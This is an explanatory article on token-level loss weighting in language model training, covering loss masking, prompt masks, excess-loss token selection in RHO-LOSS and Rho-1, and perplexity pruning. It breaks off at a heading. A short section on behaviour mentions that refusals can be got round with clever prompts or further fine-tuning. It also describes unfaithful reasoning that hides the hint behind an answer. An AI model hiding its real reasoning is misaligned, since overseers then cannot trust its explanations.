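# Token-level loss weighting and what language models learn from it

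## How a training loss is built from single tokens

Token-level loss weighting is a way of training language models in which some parts of the training text count more than others. A language model is a neural network that reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next piece, or token. Developers usually train the model to predict every token in the text they have collected, and each token counts equally. With weighting, they can give tokens different weights, or leave a token in the text the model reads without training the model to predict it. One form of weighting is standard in building chat assistants. Other, more recent forms use a second model to score each token.

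### Tokens and their losses

Tokens are words or parts of words. Language models use them because, as Roitman (2026) explains in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, single characters make sequences very long, and a list of whole words cannot cover rare or new ones. Modern vocabularies hold roughly 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. A common word such as "the" is one token, while "cryptocurrency" might split into "crypt", "ocur" and "rency".

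At each position in a text, the model produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines the token loss as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, and each halving of the probability adds 0.693. During training, the model always gets the true text up to that point rather than its own earlier predictions, so every token in a document has its own loss.

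Take the sentence "He drank a cup of nettle tea", and suppose that each word is one token. After "He drank a", a model might do as follows on the last four words:

| Token | Probability the model gave it | Token loss |
|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| of | 0.9 | 0.105 |
| nettle | 0.1 | 2.303 |
| tea | 0.8 | 0.223 |

The ordinary training loss is the mean of the right-hand column, 0.831. More than two thirds of the total comes from "nettle". Training adjusts all the model's parameters slightly to lower the mean, and repeats this over a vast number of sentences.

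### Putting weights on the losses

A weighted loss multiplies each token loss ℓₜ by a number wₜ, the loss weight, and divides by the sum of the weights:

L = Σ wₜℓₜ / Σ wₜ

If every weight is 1, the loss is the plain mean, 0.831. If "nettle" has weight 0 and the others keep weight 1, the loss is the sum of the other three divided by three, about 0.34. Giving a token weight zero is called loss masking. The loss is lower here even though the model made the same four predictions, so losses from runs with different weights are not comparable unless someone recomputes them on the same tokens.

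When the loss is averaged over only the unmasked tokens, masking some tokens increases the weight of the rest. In the four-token example, masking "nettle" raises each remaining token's share of the average from a quarter to a third. Keeping 40 of every 100 tokens makes each kept token count two and a half times as much. Dividing by the full number of tokens would avoid this, but the total signal would be smaller.

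Software usually divides the total loss by the number of kept tokens. In PyTorch, a widely used programming library, a programmer can mark a target with a special value (−100 by default), and the *CrossEntropyLoss* function leaves that target out of both the gradient and the average. When weights are fractional, the total can be divided by the sum of the weights, which gives 0.62 if "nettle" has weight 0.5. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) instead divides by the number of tokens with non-zero weight, which would give 0.54. The two rules agree when all weights are 0 or 1.

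Equal weights are the default, and they suit training that aims for a low average loss on text like the training data. In that case, as *VCORE* (2025) notes, equal weighting gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient, so each step points in the right direction apart from sampling noise. Choosing other weights means training for a different aim. *VCORE*, which proposes a weighting scheme for training on written-out reasoning, objects that equal weights spread the signal evenly over positions, regardless of how much the model can learn from each.

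A developer may set a token's weight by the role it plays in a conversation, or the weight may come from a classifier that flags harmful tokens. *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) lists methods that use the model's own uncertainty, a reference model's scores, or a second round of optimisation that learns the weights. It proposes fixed word statistics instead, because they need no second model. These statistics give more weight to tokens that are frequent in one document and rare in the rest of the collection.

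### What a zero weight does to the gradient

The gradient determines how training adjusts the model's parameters. Computing it for a single token's loss starts with the derivative with respect to the correct token's score, which equals that token's probability minus one. This derivative has size 0.9 for "nettle", which the model gave a probability of 0.1, and only 0.1 for "of", which it gave 0.9. This is why surprising tokens have more influence on training. Giving "nettle" a weight of zero removes its contribution to the gradient, so this sentence no longer teaches the model to expect "nettle" after "a cup of".

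Masking a token is weaker than training the model not to produce it. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, tried both masking risky text and a harsher "unlikelihood" loss, which penalises the model for giving the token a high probability. Yet masking can lower a token's probability indirectly, because probabilities must sum to one. Suppose "a cup of" continues with "black" 60% of the time, "green" 30% and "nettle" 10%. A model that fits the unweighted text perfectly gives the words those probabilities. If the developer masks "nettle" every time, only the other two contribute to the loss, and the best fit becomes two thirds, one third and zero. In general, the best-fitting probability of a token is proportional to its frequency in that context multiplied by its average weight there. Weights that depend only on the context,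 and not on which token follows, don't change the best-fitting probabilities. Real models don't fit perfectly, and they use the same parameters in other contexts, where "nettle" may still count towards the loss.

The masked word also remains in the text. The model predicts "tea" from the position of "nettle", so the loss on "tea" directly trains the internal representation of "nettle". It also trains the representations at "a", "cup" and "of", because a transformer, the usual architecture, draws on earlier positions through a mechanism called attention. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) isolated this effect by blocking the training signal from later losses to earlier positions. On an artificial task that required the model to work out a quantity several steps before it was needed, ordinary training reached a loss of 0.0074. With the signal blocked,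 the loss was 1.26, no better than always answering zero. On natural text, blocking the signal made small models' predictions only slightly worse, but had a larger effect on a model with 2.8 billion parameters. Every position kept its own loss in these experiments, so they show that later losses can train earlier representations but don't measure how much this happens for a masked token.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) splits the full gradient for any one position into three parts. The first comes from that position's own prediction, the second from later predictions that use information from that position, and the third from everything else, which contributes because the model uses the same parameters at every position. Masking the position's own prediction removes the first part and leaves the other two.

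Their study of a model trained on moves in the board game Othello gives a rough idea of how large these influences are. Some squares on the board don't affect which moves are legal next, so the immediate prediction doesn't train the model to represent them, much as with a masked token. For these squares, the influence of the direct part was statistically indistinguishable from zero (a 95% interval from −4.69 to 2.74). Later predictions contributed between 0.55 and 3.05, and shared parameters between 2.93 and 9.91. The model still represented the squares, but the combined influence was lower, at 4.42 to 10.07, compared with 12.14 to 19.05 for squares that did affect the next move. By analogy, a masked token should still influence what the model represents, but less than a kept token does.

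### Masking, removal and dropping the document

Developers can also use blunter methods to make a model learn less from a passage. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compare loss masking with token removal, which masks the loss on the unwanted token and also replaces the token with a placeholder. If the unwanted token is "nettle" in "a cup of nettle tea", masking still trains the model to predict "tea" after "a cup of nettle", whereas removal trains it to predict "tea" after "a cup of" and a blank. Masking keeps the context coherent for the tokens that still contribute to the loss, but it lets the model form some representation of the masked material. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

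Dropping the whole document is simpler still, but it discards every harmless token along with the unwanted ones. If a developer keeps a document because it is mostly harmless, the model can still learn a good deal from short unwanted passages. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned basic French from short passages of it in English pages. To remove that French by dropping documents, a developer would have to discard a large amount of English.

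### Stages of training and the prompt mask

Several stages of training use the same token loss. The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token on an enormous and mostly unsorted body of text. For leading models, this text runs to between one and fifteen trillion tokens, according to Roitman. Continual pretraining applies the same method to new text, often chosen for a subject such as mathematics or code. It can be done on a small scale. For example, Wang and colleagues continued training a one-billion-parameter model for about four billion tokens to test the effect of masking.

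Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on example conversations, which pair each prompt with a response worth imitating. Jurafsky and Martin describe a last stage, preference alignment, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse responses. The objective in this stage is no longer a plain average of token losses. In Rathi and Radford's rough account, pretraining gives a model its capabilities more or less indiscriminately, and later training brings them out in a usable form.

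The most familiar mask is used in fine-tuning. The developer wants a model that writes answers, not users' questions, so the loss covers the response and leaves out the prompt. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a study of fine-tuning on openly available data, gives a weight of 1 to tokens in the assistant's turns and 0 to all others, including the user's later turns in a long chat. The response attends to the prompt, so the loss on the response also trains the model's representation of the question. Roitman's statement that prompt tokens "receive no gradient" therefore holds only for the predictions of those tokens.

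Researchers have not settled whether zero is the best weight for prompts. *Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Huerta-Enochian and Ko, 2024) found that when training responses were short, a small prompt weight of 0.01 to 0.5 helped on multiple-choice and short-answer tests, while a weight near 1 worked better for long answers. *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025) reports a single comparison, in which the average score was 38.7 with the prompt masked and 39.4 with it unmasked.

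Chatterjee and colleagues ran the most extensive test, training 525 models from five base models and three datasets with prompt and response weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. The usual setting, 0 for prompts and 1 for responses, did not give the best average score in any of the 15 pairings of model and dataset. The best setting for each pairing beat it by about 6.5% on average, with gains between 0.45% and 20%. These gains are somewhat overstated because the study picked the best of 35 settings using the same tests that measured the gain. The study still shows that the choice of weights, which most developers make by habit, can noticeably change results.

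### Capability and three kinds of behaviour

Test scores of this sort mostly measure capability, which is what a model can do when given a task. Safety behaviour is whether it refuses harmful requests, answers harmless ones and avoids harmful output. A model that refuses to explain how to make a poison may still hold the information, and Rathi and Radford point out that users can often get past such a refusal with a cleverly worded prompt or a little further fine-tuning. Refusing every request is also a failure, because it avoids harmful output only by making the model useless.

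A model is honest when it asserts what it has grounds for, with fitting confidence, and abstains otherwise. Honesty does not automatically increase with knowledge. A weak model can be honest while answering "I don't know" to most questions, but a strong model that presents an invented reference as confidently as a real one is not honest.

Many models now write out their reasoning before giving an answer. This reasoning is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. For example, a model might choose an answer because of a hint in the question, then write a derivation that never mentions the hint. That reasoning is unfaithful even if the answer is right and every step is valid. A benchmark that marks only final answers cannot detect this.

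Research on token weighting contains three views. The first is that selecting tokens speeds up learning, because much of any text is noise or already familiar, and a model that trains on the right tokens needs less data to reach the same ability. *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss* credits selective language modeling with this kind of efficiency gain. That method trains only on the tokens where the model's loss most exceeds a reference model's. The second view is that selection adds little, and that ordinary training on decent text works nearly as well without the computation needed to score every token. The third is that weights shape a model's outputs and behavior, because they determine which continuations it is trained to produce and which it only receives as context. On this view, when a reference model sets the weights, its tendencies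 affect which continuations the model is trained to produce.

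## Selecting tokens by excess loss

A token's loss can be high because the model still has something to learn or because nobody could have predicted the token. In the earlier example, the loss on "nettle" may be high because the model's training text contained too little about nettle tea, or because the preceding words leave open which of a dozen teas the man drank. More training would help in the first case but achieve little in the second, even though the loss is the same in both.

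When the training model has high loss on a token, excess-loss selection uses a reference model to judge whether the token is worth training on. If the reference model gives the token a high probability, the token is predictable, and the training model can probably learn to predict it too. If the reference model also does badly, training on other tokens is probably more useful. The view that selection speeds up learning is based on this comparison, a version of which researchers used well before today's language models existed.

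### Comparing the losses of two models

In *Intelligent Selection of Language Model Training Data*, Moore and Lewis (2010) wanted a language model for the proceedings of the European Parliament and had a much larger collection of general text to build it from. Their models estimated the probability of each word from the three words before it. Machine translation and speech recognition systems used such models.

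The method needs two small models. One learns from the parliamentary text, I, and the other from a random sample of the general collection, N. Each sentence s in the general collection then gets the score

H_I(s) − H_N(s)

where H is the average token loss over the sentence. A low score means that the parliamentary model predicts the sentence better than the general model does. Moore and Lewis kept every sentence whose score fell below a threshold, and chose the threshold that gave the best predictions on parliamentary text they had held back.

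The second term corrects for sentences that have a low loss under any model. "Thank you very much" has a low loss under both the parliamentary and the general model, so it is poor evidence that a text resembles a parliamentary debate. Bayes' rule justifies the correction more formally. If the general collection contains a hidden subset with the same statistics as the parliamentary text, the probability that a sentence belongs to this subset is proportional to P(s | I) / P(s | N), the ratio of its probabilities under the two models. The score is the negative logarithm of that ratio, divided by the number of words. Without the division, the score depended almost entirely on sentence length (a correlation of −0.92), and selecting by it was not significantly better than selecting at random.

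The general collection held 3.4 billion tokens, and the parliamentary training text held 48 million. Moore and Lewis measured success by perplexity, the exponential of the average token loss, so lower is better. A model trained on the whole general collection had a perplexity of 135 on new parliamentary text, and random subsets always did worse. Selecting sentences by the parliamentary model's loss alone brought perplexity down to 124, using 36% of the collection. Selecting by the difference between that loss and a general model's loss brought it down to 101, using less than 7%. Moore and Lewis did not test whether translations improved.

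The score works only if the two models differ. *Cynical Selection of Language Model Training Data* notes in its abstract (reproduced in Ohio State University's *Clippers 10/13*) that if both models' training texts come from the same distribution, every sentence scores zero and the sentences can't be ranked. The choice of text for the first model therefore determines what the method selects.

### Reducible loss

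Moore and Lewis scored all their text once, before training. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, instead compared losses during training, mostly on image classifiers. At each step their method, RHO-LOSS (reducible holdout loss selection), draws a large batch of examples, scores them all, and trains on the best-scoring tenth.

The derivation starts from a holdout set, which is data from the same source that the model doesn't train on. The ideal example to train on next is the one that would most improve the model's predictions on this set. Finding it by brute force would mean training on every candidate in turn and measuring the result, which is far too expensive. Bayes' rule offers a way round this. Let D be the data the model has already trained on, H the holdout set, and (x, y) a candidate example with input x and label y. Then

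log p(H labels | D and the candidate) = log p(y | x; D, H) − log p(y | x; D) + log p(H labels | D)

The last term is the same for every candidate, so it can't affect the ranking. The other two are losses with their signs reversed, and the best candidate is therefore the one that maximises

loss on y of a model trained on D − loss on y of a model trained on D and H

Training on an example helps the model predict the holdout set as much as training on the holdout set would help it predict the example. How much the holdout set helps is much easier to compute, because it doesn't require training on each example first.

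Three approximations reduce the compute needed to calculate the score. Ordinary gradient training replaces exact Bayesian updating. The second model trains only on the holdout set, so its losses need to be computed only once. It can also be much smaller than the main model. Mindermann and colleagues call the second model's loss the irreducible loss, because it estimates the loss that would remain no matter how long the main model trained. The reducible loss is the main model's loss minus the irreducible loss.

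These shortcuts change which examples score highest. On an easy dataset of handwritten digits, the researchers compared the rankings with those from a version of the score that takes far more compute. The rank correlation was about 0.75 after the first approximation, 0.63 after the second and 0.51 after the third. The final score therefore only roughly approximates the quantity in the derivation, although it worked well in their training runs.

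RHO-LOSS skips three kinds of examples. Examples the model has already learnt have a low training loss, and the reducible loss can't be higher than the training loss. Mislabelled examples, such as a photograph of a coat labelled "sock", have a high training loss, but the holdout model can't predict the wrong label either, so the difference between the two losses is small. Unusual examples may also score low even when their labels are correct, because the holdout set contains few examples like them and the holdout model predicts them badly. Such examples are less relevant for lowering average loss on data similar to the holdout set.

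Selecting the examples with the highest loss would handle the first of these cases and fail on the other two. When the researchers randomly switched each label in a standard image dataset with 10% probability, training on the highest-loss examples gave a final accuracy of 28%, compared with 85% for uniform sampling and 91% for RHO-LOSS.

The main result for RHO-LOSS came from Clothing-1M, a set of a million clothing photographs from the web with many wrong labels. RHO-LOSS needed on average 18 times fewer training steps than uniform sampling to reach the same accuracy, and its final accuracy was 72%, compared with 70% for uniform sampling. It reduced computation by a factor of only 2.7, because the model has to score ten examples for every one it trains on.

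Mindermann and colleagues also raised a concern about minority groups in the data. Selection might favour these groups, because the model learns the majority groups sooner, or neglect them, because they contribute little to the holdout loss. The holdout set implicitly specifies what the model should be good at, so a developer could choose one that represents all groups equally.

### Four loss trajectories

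Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) applied the method to single tokens in *RHO-1*. They first examined how token losses change during ordinary training by continuing to pretrain TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 15 billion tokens of OpenWebMath, a collection of web pages about mathematics. After every billion tokens, they measured the loss on each of about 320,000 validation tokens. They then fitted a straight line to each token's losses and sorted the tokens by how far the line rose or fell.

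| Trajectory | Rule | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Stays low | Changes by at most 0.2 and ends at or below the average loss | 51% |
| Falls | Falls by more than 0.2 | 26% |
| Rises | Rises by more than 0.2 | 12% |
| Stays high | Changes by at most 0.2 and ends above the average loss | 11% |

Only about a quarter of tokens improved noticeably. The shares were almost the same for Mistral-7B, a stronger model with seven billion parameters. The losses of many tokens fluctuated without settling. A large share of these tokens came from messy text such as timetables, bibliographic references and strings of symbols, though some were ordinary conjunctions and punctuation. On Microsoft Research's podcast *Abstracts* (2024), co-author Weizhu Chen gave two everyday examples of tokens that a model can't predict: the surname that follows a first name, and a parcel's serial number.

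These figures suggest, but don't prove, that much of ordinary training is wasted. A token with a low loss already has little influence on the gradient, so the 51% account for far less than 51% of the training signal. The loss on some of them may also have stayed low because the model kept training on them. Lin and colleagues later found that the loss on unselected tokens rose significantly once training left them out. The tokens whose loss stays high are stronger evidence of waste, because they produce large gradients throughout training and yet their loss barely falls.

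### How Rho-1 chooses its tokens

Rho-1 is the name of the models that the team trained with selective language modeling. The method has three steps.

1. A reference model trains in the ordinary way on a small body of high-quality text.
2. The reference model scores every token in the large training corpus. The reference loss of a token xᵢ is L_ref(xᵢ) = −ln p_ref(xᵢ | earlier tokens).
3. The main model trains on the large corpus. In each batch, the software computes the excess loss of every token, ranks the tokens, and applies the training loss only to the top k%.

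The excess loss is the difference between the two models' losses:

L_excess(xᵢ) = L_train(xᵢ) − L_ref(xᵢ) = ln( p_ref(xᵢ) / p_train(xᵢ) )

It is positive when the reference model gives the token a higher probability than the training model does. If a batch has N tokens, the loss for the batch is

L = −(1 / (N · k%)) Σ I(xᵢ) ln p_train(xᵢ | earlier tokens)

where I(xᵢ) is 1 for a token in the top k% and 0 for any other. This is loss masking, so the model still reads the unselected tokens. The reference model affects only the choice of tokens. The target at each position is still the token that the human writer put there.

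The team kept 60% of tokens when training the 1.1-billion-parameter model and 70% when training the 7-billion-parameter model. The team chose these ratios by trial and error. In short runs of five billion tokens with the smaller model, keeping about 60% of tokens gave the best results.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that excess loss is mathematically identical to the score in RHO-LOSS, and that other researchers had found selection within batches to be computationally inefficient. Rho-1 differs mainly in its scale, in selecting tokens rather than whole examples, and in the text used to train the reference model. Mindermann and colleagues trained their second model on a random sample of similar data, so its losses measured whether an example was learnable. Lin and colleagues trained Rho-1's reference model on text they judged to be good. A high excess loss therefore means that a token is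 learnable and fits the chosen text, so the method is close to that of Moore and Lewis.

In *BLADE*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) support the rule with a derivation. They set out to choose the tokens that would minimise loss on a validation set, and derived the same procedure of keeping the top share by excess loss. Their reference model has to learn from the validation data and also keep up with the training model. They argue that a fixed reference, like the one in Rho-1, becomes less useful as the training model improves.

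### Four tokens and a 50% cut

Suppose a batch consists of four tokens from a mathematics forum. The first is "hypotenuse" in an explanation of a triangle problem, the second is part of a random-looking post number, the third is "of" after "the square root", and the fourth is "perhaps" in a sentence where the writer is unsure of a step.

| Token | Training model's probability | Reference model's probability | Training loss | Reference loss | Excess loss | Kept at 50%? |
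|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "hypotenuse" | 0.05 | 0.60 | 2.996 | 0.511 | 2.48 | Yes |
| part of a post number | 0.001 | 0.001 | 6.908 | 6.908 | 0.00 | No |
| "of" | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.051 | 0.030 | 0.02 | Yes |
| "perhaps" | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1.609 | 2.996 | −1.39 | No |

With ordinary training, the post number accounts for 60% of the total loss on these tokens, although the model can learn nothing useful from it. After the cut, "hypotenuse" accounts for 98%. Selection has moved nearly all of the training signal to a token the model can learn from, without changing the text or the model. Selecting by high loss alone would have ranked the post number first.

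The other selected token, "of", offers the model almost nothing more to learn. It is selected because the method keeps the top half of the tokens, and its excess loss of 0.02 ranks above the next token's zero. In a real batch of a million tokens, a token needs a higher excess loss to be selected, but a fixed ratio still forces the method to keep some tokens of little value when few good ones are available, and to discard some useful ones when there are many.

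"Perhaps" drops out for a different reason from the post number, which is noise. The training model predicts "perhaps" fairly well, but the reference model gives it a low probability, so its excess loss is negative. That low probability is what one might expect if the curated text consists of confident worked solutions. The score doesn't account for whether the writer had good reason to be unsure.

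Unlike a permanent mask, selection would not drive the probability of "perhaps" to zero. If the training model's probability for it fell to 0.03, the excess loss would become ln(0.05/0.03), or about 0.51, and the token would again have a good chance of being selected. The method thus tends to draw the training model's probabilities towards the reference model's. In the Microsoft Research interview, Chen likened the method to distillation, in which one model learns from another model's predictions.

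### The results

Lin and colleagues released their paper in April 2024. The NeurIPS version, *Not All Tokens Are What You Need for Pretraining*, was a runner-up for that year's best paper award. The researchers compared Rho-1 with models trained from the same base model on the same corpus without token selection. The table gives average accuracies in per cent.

| Comparison | Number of tests | Ordinary training | With selection | Gain in points |
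|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 1.1 billion parameters | 9 | 21.6 | 38.1 | 16.5 |
| Mathematics, 7 billion parameters | 9 | 55.8 | 66.2 | 10.4 |
| Mathematics after shared fine-tuning, 1.1 billion | 7 | 50.7 | 56.9 | 6.2 |
| Mathematics after shared fine-tuning, 7 billion | 7 | 72.6 | 75.3 | 2.7 |
| Mathematics, reference trained on the ordinary corpus, 1.1 billion | 6 | 21.5 | 24.8 | 3.3 |

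The first two rows are the main evidence that selection speeds up learning. Before this training, TinyLlama averaged 13.4 on the nine tests. Ordinary training on fifteen billion tokens added about 8 points, and selection on the same text added about another 16. Selection raised the smaller model's score from 6.4 to 29.8 on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 2.4 to 14.0 on MATH, a set of competition problems. The selected models reached the ordinary models' accuracy on these two tests five to ten times faster.

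One of the nine tests, taken from the American SAT, has only 32 questions. The larger model gains 18.8 points on it, or about six questions. Without this test, that model's average gain would fall only to about 9.5 points, so the result doesn't depend on it.

The team also trained TinyLlama on 80 billion tokens of general text, code and mathematics. Selection raised the average over 15 general tests by 6.8 points, with gains of more than 10 points in code and mathematics. TinyLlama had already trained on most of this text, so it apparently learned more from familiar material with selection than it could have with ordinary training.

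Selecting tokens reduces computation by less than it reduces the number of training tokens counted. Lin and colleagues list 9 billion training tokens for the smaller model, against 15 billion for ordinary training, but the model still processed all 15 billion. The reference model also has to process the corpus once. According to Mindermann and colleagues, computing predictions takes at most a third of the computation of a full training step. Scoring with a reference model of the same size would then add up to a third to the computation needed for training, and the scores can be stored and reused. This is a modest addition if training really does reach the same accuracy five times sooner.

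Lin and colleagues also compared their larger model with DeepSeekMath-7B, a specialised model trained on 500 billion mathematical tokens. Their averages were close, at 66.2 and 68.4, so the paper claims that Rho-1 matched DeepSeekMath with 3% of the tokens. That percentage leaves out the earlier training of Mistral-7B, the model they started from, which already averaged 52.0 before the experiment.

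These scores are all now outdated. *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned* (2026) reports a MATH score of about 40 for the open model Qwen3.5-9B before any fine-tuning. The larger of the two Rho-1 models scored 31.0, though the test set-ups may differ. Researchers still use the method, however. The same 2026 study uses Rho-1's rule as a baseline for fine-tuning, and *ReMiT* (2026) adapts the idea by using a model trained with reinforcement learning as the reference and giving tokens graded weights.

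### How much of the gain comes from the reference text

The comparison in the main results involves a difference in data as well as in token selection. The mathematical reference model had trained three times over on 0.5 billion high-quality tokens, some from datasets that people had curated and some from problems and solutions written by GPT models. Neither the baseline nor Rho-1 trained on this text, but Rho-1's loss weights carried information from it. For the general experiment, the reference model trained on 1.9 billion tokens from open datasets of instructions and answers.

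Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra text rather than from selection. The main results don't include a model trained on the web pages and the curated text together without selection, which would have helped to separate the two effects.

The closest thing to such a test is an experiment that Lin and colleagues call self-reference. They trained the reference model on OpenWebMath, so it had no access to better text, and used it to select tokens from the same corpus. When they dropped the 30% of tokens with the highest reference loss, the average over six tests rose from 21.5 to 23.9. They also tried dropping tokens at positions where the reference model was most uncertain about what came next. Keeping only the tokens that passed both filters gave the best average, 24.8.

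On the same six tests, the Rho-1 model with the curated reference gained 22.6 points, so the gain without the curated text was about a seventh as large. The self-reference runs also used a different scoring rule, ranking tokens by the reference model's loss or uncertainty instead of excess loss. This change was reasonable because, as with the method of Moore and Lewis, two models that have learnt from the same distribution end up with similar losses, and the difference between them contains little information. But because both the text and the scoring rule changed, we can't tell from these experiments how much of the lost gain was due to each.

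The smaller gain appears to be real. Lin and colleagues tried 21 combinations of score and ratio, and 19 of them beat ordinary training. The two that didn't were the strictest cuts using a single score, which kept only half of the tokens and averaged 20.7 and 19.8. The largest gain, 3.3 points, probably overstates the benefit a little because it is the highest of 21 results on the same tests. Most of the others gained between 1 and 2.5 points. Filtering out noise seems to help somewhat on its own, as long as the filter isn't too strict.

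A further experiment used a reference model much smaller than the model in training. When TinyLlama selected the tokens for Llama-2-7B, the average on the mathematics tests rose from 43.5 to 44.4, far less than the 10.4-point gain for Mistral-7B with a reference model of its own size. The base models also differ, so the reference model's size may not be the only cause, but the result makes it less likely that a small reference model could provide most of the benefit.

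Fine-tuning also narrowed the gap. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned both the models trained on selected tokens and the ordinary models on the same 69,000 worked problems, whose solutions use a programming tool. After fine-tuning, the average advantage from token selection was 6.2 points for the smaller model and 2.7 for the larger. These averages cover a partly different set of tests from the main results. On the six tests in both sets, the advantage fell from 21.2 points to 6.4 for the smaller model and from 10.4 to 2.8 for the larger.

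One explanation is that fine-tuning gave the ordinary models much of the practice that selection had already given the others, on text that looks like worked answers to test questions. Higher scores also leave less room for improvement, and using a tool changes what the tests measure. Models trained with selection still score higher after fine-tuning, and those scores are a better guide to what users would notice because developers nearly always fine-tune a model before releasing it.

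As further evidence, Lin and colleagues report that selection sharply lowered the loss on MetaMath, a set of mathematical problems and solutions, while ordinary training lowered it much less. But the reference model was trained partly on MetaMath, so the result confirms that selection steers a model towards the reference text and is weaker evidence that the model improved at mathematics in general. They also report that accuracy improved as the loss on selected tokens fell and the loss on unselected tokens rose, and conclude that training on unselected tokens may do harm. That conclusion rests on five training checkpoints, and a model specialising in mathematics would show the same pattern even if the unselected tokens were harmless.

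### What the tests measured

The reported tests all measure capability, and none measures safety behaviour, honesty or faithful reasoning. The appendices list ten mathematics benchmarks and general benchmarks covering school and university subjects, common sense, reading comprehension, questions in several languages, and programming.

Lin and colleagues report observing no adverse effects, such as biases, from the higher loss on unselected tokens, but this is weak reassurance without a test for biases. The higher loss means the model became worse at predicting a large part of its training text, and we can't tell from the benchmarks what was in that part. If it contained words like "perhaps", a mathematics test that marks only the final answer would not detect the change.

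In the appendices, Lin and colleagues suggest training a reference model to emphasise helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, then using it to select pretraining tokens, which might make the base model "natively aligned" before any fine-tuning. They didn't test this proposal. Their experiments used models of up to seven billion parameters and datasets of up to 100 billion tokens, and they acknowledge that very large models may learn to focus on the useful tokens without any selection.

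## Data pruning and other ways to select training text

Rho-1 masks individual tokens using scores from a reference model trained on curated text. Other methods get their scores from a different source, use them differently, or both. The scores can come from a small model trained on the same corpus, the model being trained, or an earlier copy of it. Developers can then drop whole documents, mask some tokens, or only lower the tokens' weight.

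Suppose a web page contains the words "The capital of Australia is Canberra click here to subscribe". The first part is a fact, and the rest is boilerplate, the stock text that a website repeats on all its pages. A method that drops whole documents must keep or drop both parts, while one that works on tokens can treat them differently. Whether it gives the fact more weight depends on how it scores tokens.

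### Pruning documents by perplexity

The perplexity of a document z with n tokens is

PPL(z) = exp( (1/n) Σ ℓₜ )

A perplexity of 20 means that the model's uncertainty about each token was, on average, equivalent to a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. To prune a corpus, a developer ranks every document by its perplexity under a reference model and keeps the low, middle or high part of the ranking.

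Moore and Lewis's score measured resemblance to a target text. In perplexity pruning, researchers usually train the reference model on a random sample of the corpus itself, so its perplexity is closer to a measure of difficulty. Documents with very low perplexity tend to be repetitive, while those with very high perplexity may be garbled or may contain a lot of unusual information. Researchers have had to find out which part of the ranking to keep by training on each.

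Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *When Less is More*, did this with 7.6 billion tokens of web text that had already passed through rule-based filters. They trained models of 124 million parameters on different parts of the ranking and measured perplexity on new text from the same source. The middle of the ranking worked best. Compared with training on the full corpus, keeping the middle half lowered test perplexity by 0.97%, and keeping only the middle 30% lowered it by 0.80%. They also tried two more elaborate scores, one measuring the model's prediction error early in training and the other measuring how much of a passage a model could recite word for word, but neither beat training on the full corpus.

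These gains are small, and they came from scores computed by a reference model with 52 billion parameters, over 400 times the size of the models being trained. All the small models trained for the same number of steps, so pruning reduced the amount of distinct text needed but not the computation. A model trained on 30% of the corpus went through its text about 14 times, compared with about four times for a model trained on the full corpus.

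In *Perplexed by Perplexity*, Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024) reversed the sizes, using a reference model with 125 million parameters to select text for models with one and three billion. They drew the text from the Pile, which combines 22 sources such as scientific papers, legal text and code, and from Dolma, which is 81% web pages. The table gives the average score of the one-billion-parameter models on 33 question-answering tasks, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

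| Text kept | The Pile | Dolma |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 13.73 | 13.84 |
| Half with the lowest perplexity | 9.56 | 12.96 |
| Middle half | 13.50 | 15.35 |
| Half with the highest perplexity | 15.62 | 14.52 |

The best rule for Dolma slightly lowers the score on the Pile. Ankner and colleagues offer no theory that predicts which rule will suit a dataset, but their analysis of the text that survived pruning suggests a reason for the difference. In the Pile, keeping high-perplexity text nearly doubled the share of two large web collections and cut the shares of medical papers, scientific preprints and code to a third or less of their original values. Code and papers follow strict conventions, which probably makes them easier to predict than web pages. Much of the effect of pruning the Pile may therefore come from changing the mixture of sources. Dolma is already mostly web pages, so pruning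 it mainly selects among them, and the pages with the highest and lowest perplexity may both be poor training text.

The change in mixture may also weaken symbolic problem solving. For the three-billion-parameter model on the Pile, the overall average rose from 18.63 to 20.67, but the symbolic problem solving score fell from 4.88 to 2.91. On Dolma, that score fell from 4.40 to 3.30. These scores are close to chance, so the differences are weak evidence, though one would expect a drop after removing code and technical papers.

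Models trained on pruned data reached the ordinary models' accuracy in 1.14 to 1.45 times fewer steps. With five times as much training, the accuracy gain stayed about the same on the Pile (from 1.89 to 1.74 points) but fell from 1.51 to 0.84 points on Dolma. Pruning also made the models worse at predicting the original corpus. On the Pile, it raised test perplexity from 7.83 to 8.51 while improving accuracy on the tasks. Marion and colleagues judged their methods mainly by test perplexity, which would have led them to reject the best setting that Ankner and colleagues found.

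More recent methods edit the text within each document. In *SELECting over Tokens*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues argue that rules based on coarse statistics for a whole document can't locate the noise within it. An earlier approach had a language model write a small cleaning program for each document, but this takes a lot of computation on a large corpus and can add invented text. Tong and colleagues propose classifying the tokens instead. On the page about Canberra, such a classifier could remove the invitation to subscribe and keep the fact.

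### ESLM: scores from the model in training

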